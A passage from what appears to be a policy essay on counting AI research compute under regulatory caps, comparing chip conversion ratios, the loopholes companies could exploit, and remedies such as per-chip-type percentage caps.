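3,795 ÷ (8,500 + 3,795) = 31%

If a GB300 counts as 25 H100s:

1,500 × 25 = 37,500

37,500 ÷ (8,500 + 37,500) = 82%

In all three cases the chips and jobs are the same, but the developer is exactly at the cap in one, at twice the cap in another and at more than five times the cap in the third. The figure of 25 comes from Li's model of agent work on GB300s in 72-GPU racks, so 82% is reasonable if the research consists of running agents. For large training runs, 31% is probably more accurate.

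In general, if research takes a share *s* of the accelerator-hours and each research chip is worth *r* of the others, its true share is:

*rs* ÷ (1 − *s* + *rs*)

The distortion is larger, relative to the cap, when the cap is tighter. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation, suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. This leaves 5% for capabilities research. If that 5% is measured in accelerator-hours and runs on GB300s, while everything else runs on H100s, capabilities research gets 12% of the compute by 8-bit rate, or 57% if a GB300 counts as 25 H100s.

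One option in the same proposals is a temporary pause, under which companies would have to use 100% of their compute to serve customers. The choice of unit would not matter in this case, because an auditor would only have to confirm that no chip was used for anything else.

The ratio also decides which chips the developer would use for research. With the same 10,000 chips and a 15% cap, it could assign either of these amounts:

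| Unit | GB300s it could use for research | Or H100s it could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| H100e by 8-bit rate | 729 | 1,844 |
| H100e with a GB300 at 25 | 276 | 6,900 |

Under the ratio of 25 H100s to one GB300, the developer would run its training experiments on H100s. It could use 6,900 of them in place of 276 GB300s, which have only as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 700 H100s. A ratio that is right for agents would therefore leave a loophole for training, giving the developer about ten times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

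Some rules avoid compute units. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a percentage cap with a lag, under which developers could use only models at least several months old for AI research. A lag needs dates instead of conversion ratios between chips. But Lifland argues that auditors would still have to account for all the compute, since a developer could run its newest model on chips the auditors don't know about. An inventory by chip type might be enough to account for it.

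### Ways to lower a declared total

Each unit gives developers an incentive to do research on chips, or with methods, that the unit undercounts. None of the following requires a false statement:

| Unit | How a developer could lower its total | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | Use the fastest chips, or packages with more dies | A GB300-hour counts the same as an H100-hour |
| H100e by 8-bit rate | Use chips with fast memory or better links for agents | 6.7 H20s count as one H100 but have eight times the bandwidth |
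| H100e by memory bandwidth | Use chips with slow memory for training | A Rubin CPX counts as 0.60 H100e but has 5.05 times the TPP |
| TPP-hours | Avoid chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic | A GB200 counts a third less than a GB300 |
| Plain FLOP | Use models with fewer active parameters, or leave out attention | Halving the active parameters halves the total |
| FLOP weighted by bit length | Lower the precision | Moving from 8 bits to 4 halves the total |

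In SemiAnalysis' test on GLM 5.3, a GB200 produced only 14% fewer tokens than a GB300. Under a cap in TPP-hours, a developer could replace each GB300 with 1.5 GB200s and get about 29% more agent work for the same declared total.

Unusual designs cause larger errors. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an article on an online forum, points out that trackers commonly measure the bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory, a type that sits beside the processor. Chips from Groq and Cerebras have their main memory built into the processor. The Cerebras WSE-3 would therefore count as zero under a rule that counted only high-bandwidth memory, and as about 5,800 H100e, by Dean's figures, under one that counted all memory. Neither ratio is sensible for research, and a developer could choose such chips for its agents if the rule counted them as zero.

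The article similarly argues that FLOP/s figures for some designs aren't comparable with a GPU's, because each operation gets more done per unit of data. This is probably better understood as a difference in utilisation, since a multiplication is the same on either chip. Either way, a unit based on peak rates would undercount research on the chip that needs less data per operation.

A company could also understate its research compute if it can choose its own conversion ratios. If its research runs on Rubins, it could argue for the 16-bit ratio of 4.0 because some of its experiments use 16 bits, while a rival uses the 8-bit ratio of 8.8 for identical jobs. Dean and Larsen worry most about attacks that can happen without explicit deception, such as moving research to outside companies or misclassifying it. Choosing a low ratio may not require explicit deception either, because an engineer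 can usually find a defensible reason for it. A company could also revise its ratios whenever it came close to the cap. The rule could require any company that changes a ratio to restate its previous totals, so that readers can see how much of a fall came from the new ratio.

### Remedies and their limits

If a technical body set the ratios and kept them fixed between scheduled reviews, companies couldn't choose or revise their own. But a known error would remain until the next review, and developers could buy any chip it undercounted in the meantime. For chips released between reviews, the body could use the highest of each chip's datasheet ratios until an independent laboratory has tested it, which would encourage chip makers and developers to submit chips early.

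Another remedy is to use the higher of two measures, as the draft treaty does for both operations and clusters. The result depends on the order of the calculation. The treaty adds up a cluster's arithmetic and its memory separately, then checks each sum. A cluster of eight H20s and one Rubin comes to 10.0 H100e by TPP and 13.2 by memory, so it could stay unmonitored. If the rule instead took the higher figure for each chip before adding, the H20s would count as 9.6 and the Rubin as 8.8, for a total of 18.4.

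Taking the higher figure for each chip is the better method for a research cap, because a developer would give each chip the work it does best, running decode on the H20s and arithmetic-heavy work on the Rubin.

Under a percentage cap, however, counting every chip at the higher of its 8-bit and bandwidth ratios can backfire. Suppose 8,500 H20s serve customers and 1,500 GB300s do research. By 8-bit rate, the H20s count as 1,275 H100e and the GB300s as 3,795, so research makes up 75% of the total. Under the higher-ratio rule, the H20s rise to 10,115 H100e and the GB300s stay at 3,795, so the rule that looks stricter cuts the research share to 27%. A cautious percentage rule would have to count research chips at the higher ratio and all other chips at the lower one.

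A percentage cap can avoid ratios entirely if it applies to each chip type separately. Let *h* be the total hours on a chip type, *q* the research hours on it, and *w* any positive conversion ratio. If *q* ≤ 0.15 × *h* for every type, then

Σ (*w* × *q*) ≤ 0.15 × Σ (*w* × *h*)

whatever the ratios are. In the example with 8,500 H100s and 1,500 GB300s, the developer could use the equivalent of 1,275 H100s and 225 GB300s for research. That is 15% by accelerator-hours, by 8-bit rate and with a GB300 at 25 H100s. The rule would have to treat a 72-GPU rack and an eight-GPU server as different types, even if they contain the same chip.

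Such a rule would restrict how developers organise their work, but because it limits hours, the developer could still give all 1,500 GB300s to one large experiment for about 25 hours a week. A company doing all its research on GB300s would get only 4.6% of its compute, measured by 8-bit rate, well below the nominal 15%. Chips that a company keeps only for research, such as early samples of a new design, would need a small exemption. Even so, this is probably the strongest remedy for a percentage cap, because nobody has to agree on how many H100s a GB300 is worth.

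Under any of these rules, an auditor could use the raw log to recalculate old declarations when the ratios change. It would be unfair to punish a developer for exceeding a cap that it met under the ratios in force at the time. The recalculated totals would instead show whether the next cap should be lower. A developer may not want to publish its hours on each chip type, since they reveal which chips it buys and how it uses them, but it could give those figures to the auditor in confidence.

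### Percentage and absolute caps as fleets grow

A regulator could instead limit total research compute. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, another forum article, recommends a hard cap on research compute as the first of several restrictions. An absolute cap depends much more on the unit than a percentage limit does.

A percentage requires only that the ratios between a developer's own chips are right at the time of the declaration, because errors that affect every chip equally cancel out. If a company used sparse rates for its entire fleet, its declared research compute and declared total would both double, and the share would stay the same. Under an absolute cap, the same mistake would double the declared amount. An absolute cap also needs a reference chip or fixed quantity that keeps its meaning for years, and ratios that make different companies' fleets comparable.

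Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If a developer's fleet grew at that rate, an absolute cap that started at 15% of its compute would equal only 4.5% of it after one year and 1.4% after two. Under a percentage cap, the compute permitted for research would instead grow 3.3-fold a year.

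An absolute cap tightens as a developer's fleet grows, and how fast it tightens depends on the unit. Suppose a fleet grew for a year at the rates Li found for the world, 2.6-fold in 8-bit compute and 4.6-fold in agent capacity, while its number of chips grew 1.6-fold. A cap that started at 15% of the fleet would fall to 9% if it were fixed in accelerator-hours, 6% in 8-bit H100e and 3% in units of agent work.

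Revisions are also more disruptive under an absolute cap. If the technical body raised the GB300's ratio from 2.53 to 25, the declared research of the developer with 1,500 GB300s would rise nearly tenfold, from 3,795 to 37,500 H100e. Its research share would rise only 2.6-fold, from 31% to 82%, because the total would rise too.

A percentage cap needs a reliable figure for the compute a company did not use for research, and companies would gain by making that figure larger. They would benefit from high conversion ratios on chips used for other work as well as low ratios on research chips, whereas under an absolute cap they benefit only from low ratios. A regulator enforcing a percentage cap therefore has to guard against errors in both directions.

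Idle chips are the easiest way to enlarge the total. In Dean and Larsen's example, the 7% of compute that is idle counts toward the whole, so a 15% cap lets research take 16% of the compute in use. A fast-growing company might have many more chips waiting for power or installation. Epoch AI estimated that about a quarter of Meta's chips were not yet running at the end of 2025. With a quarter of its chips idle, a company under the same cap could devote 20% of its compute in use to research. Broken chips would have the same effect if they stayed on the books until someone certified their destruction, as in the draft treaty. Since Dean and Larsen have companies report idle compute separately, a regulator could leave it out and apply the cap to compute in use.
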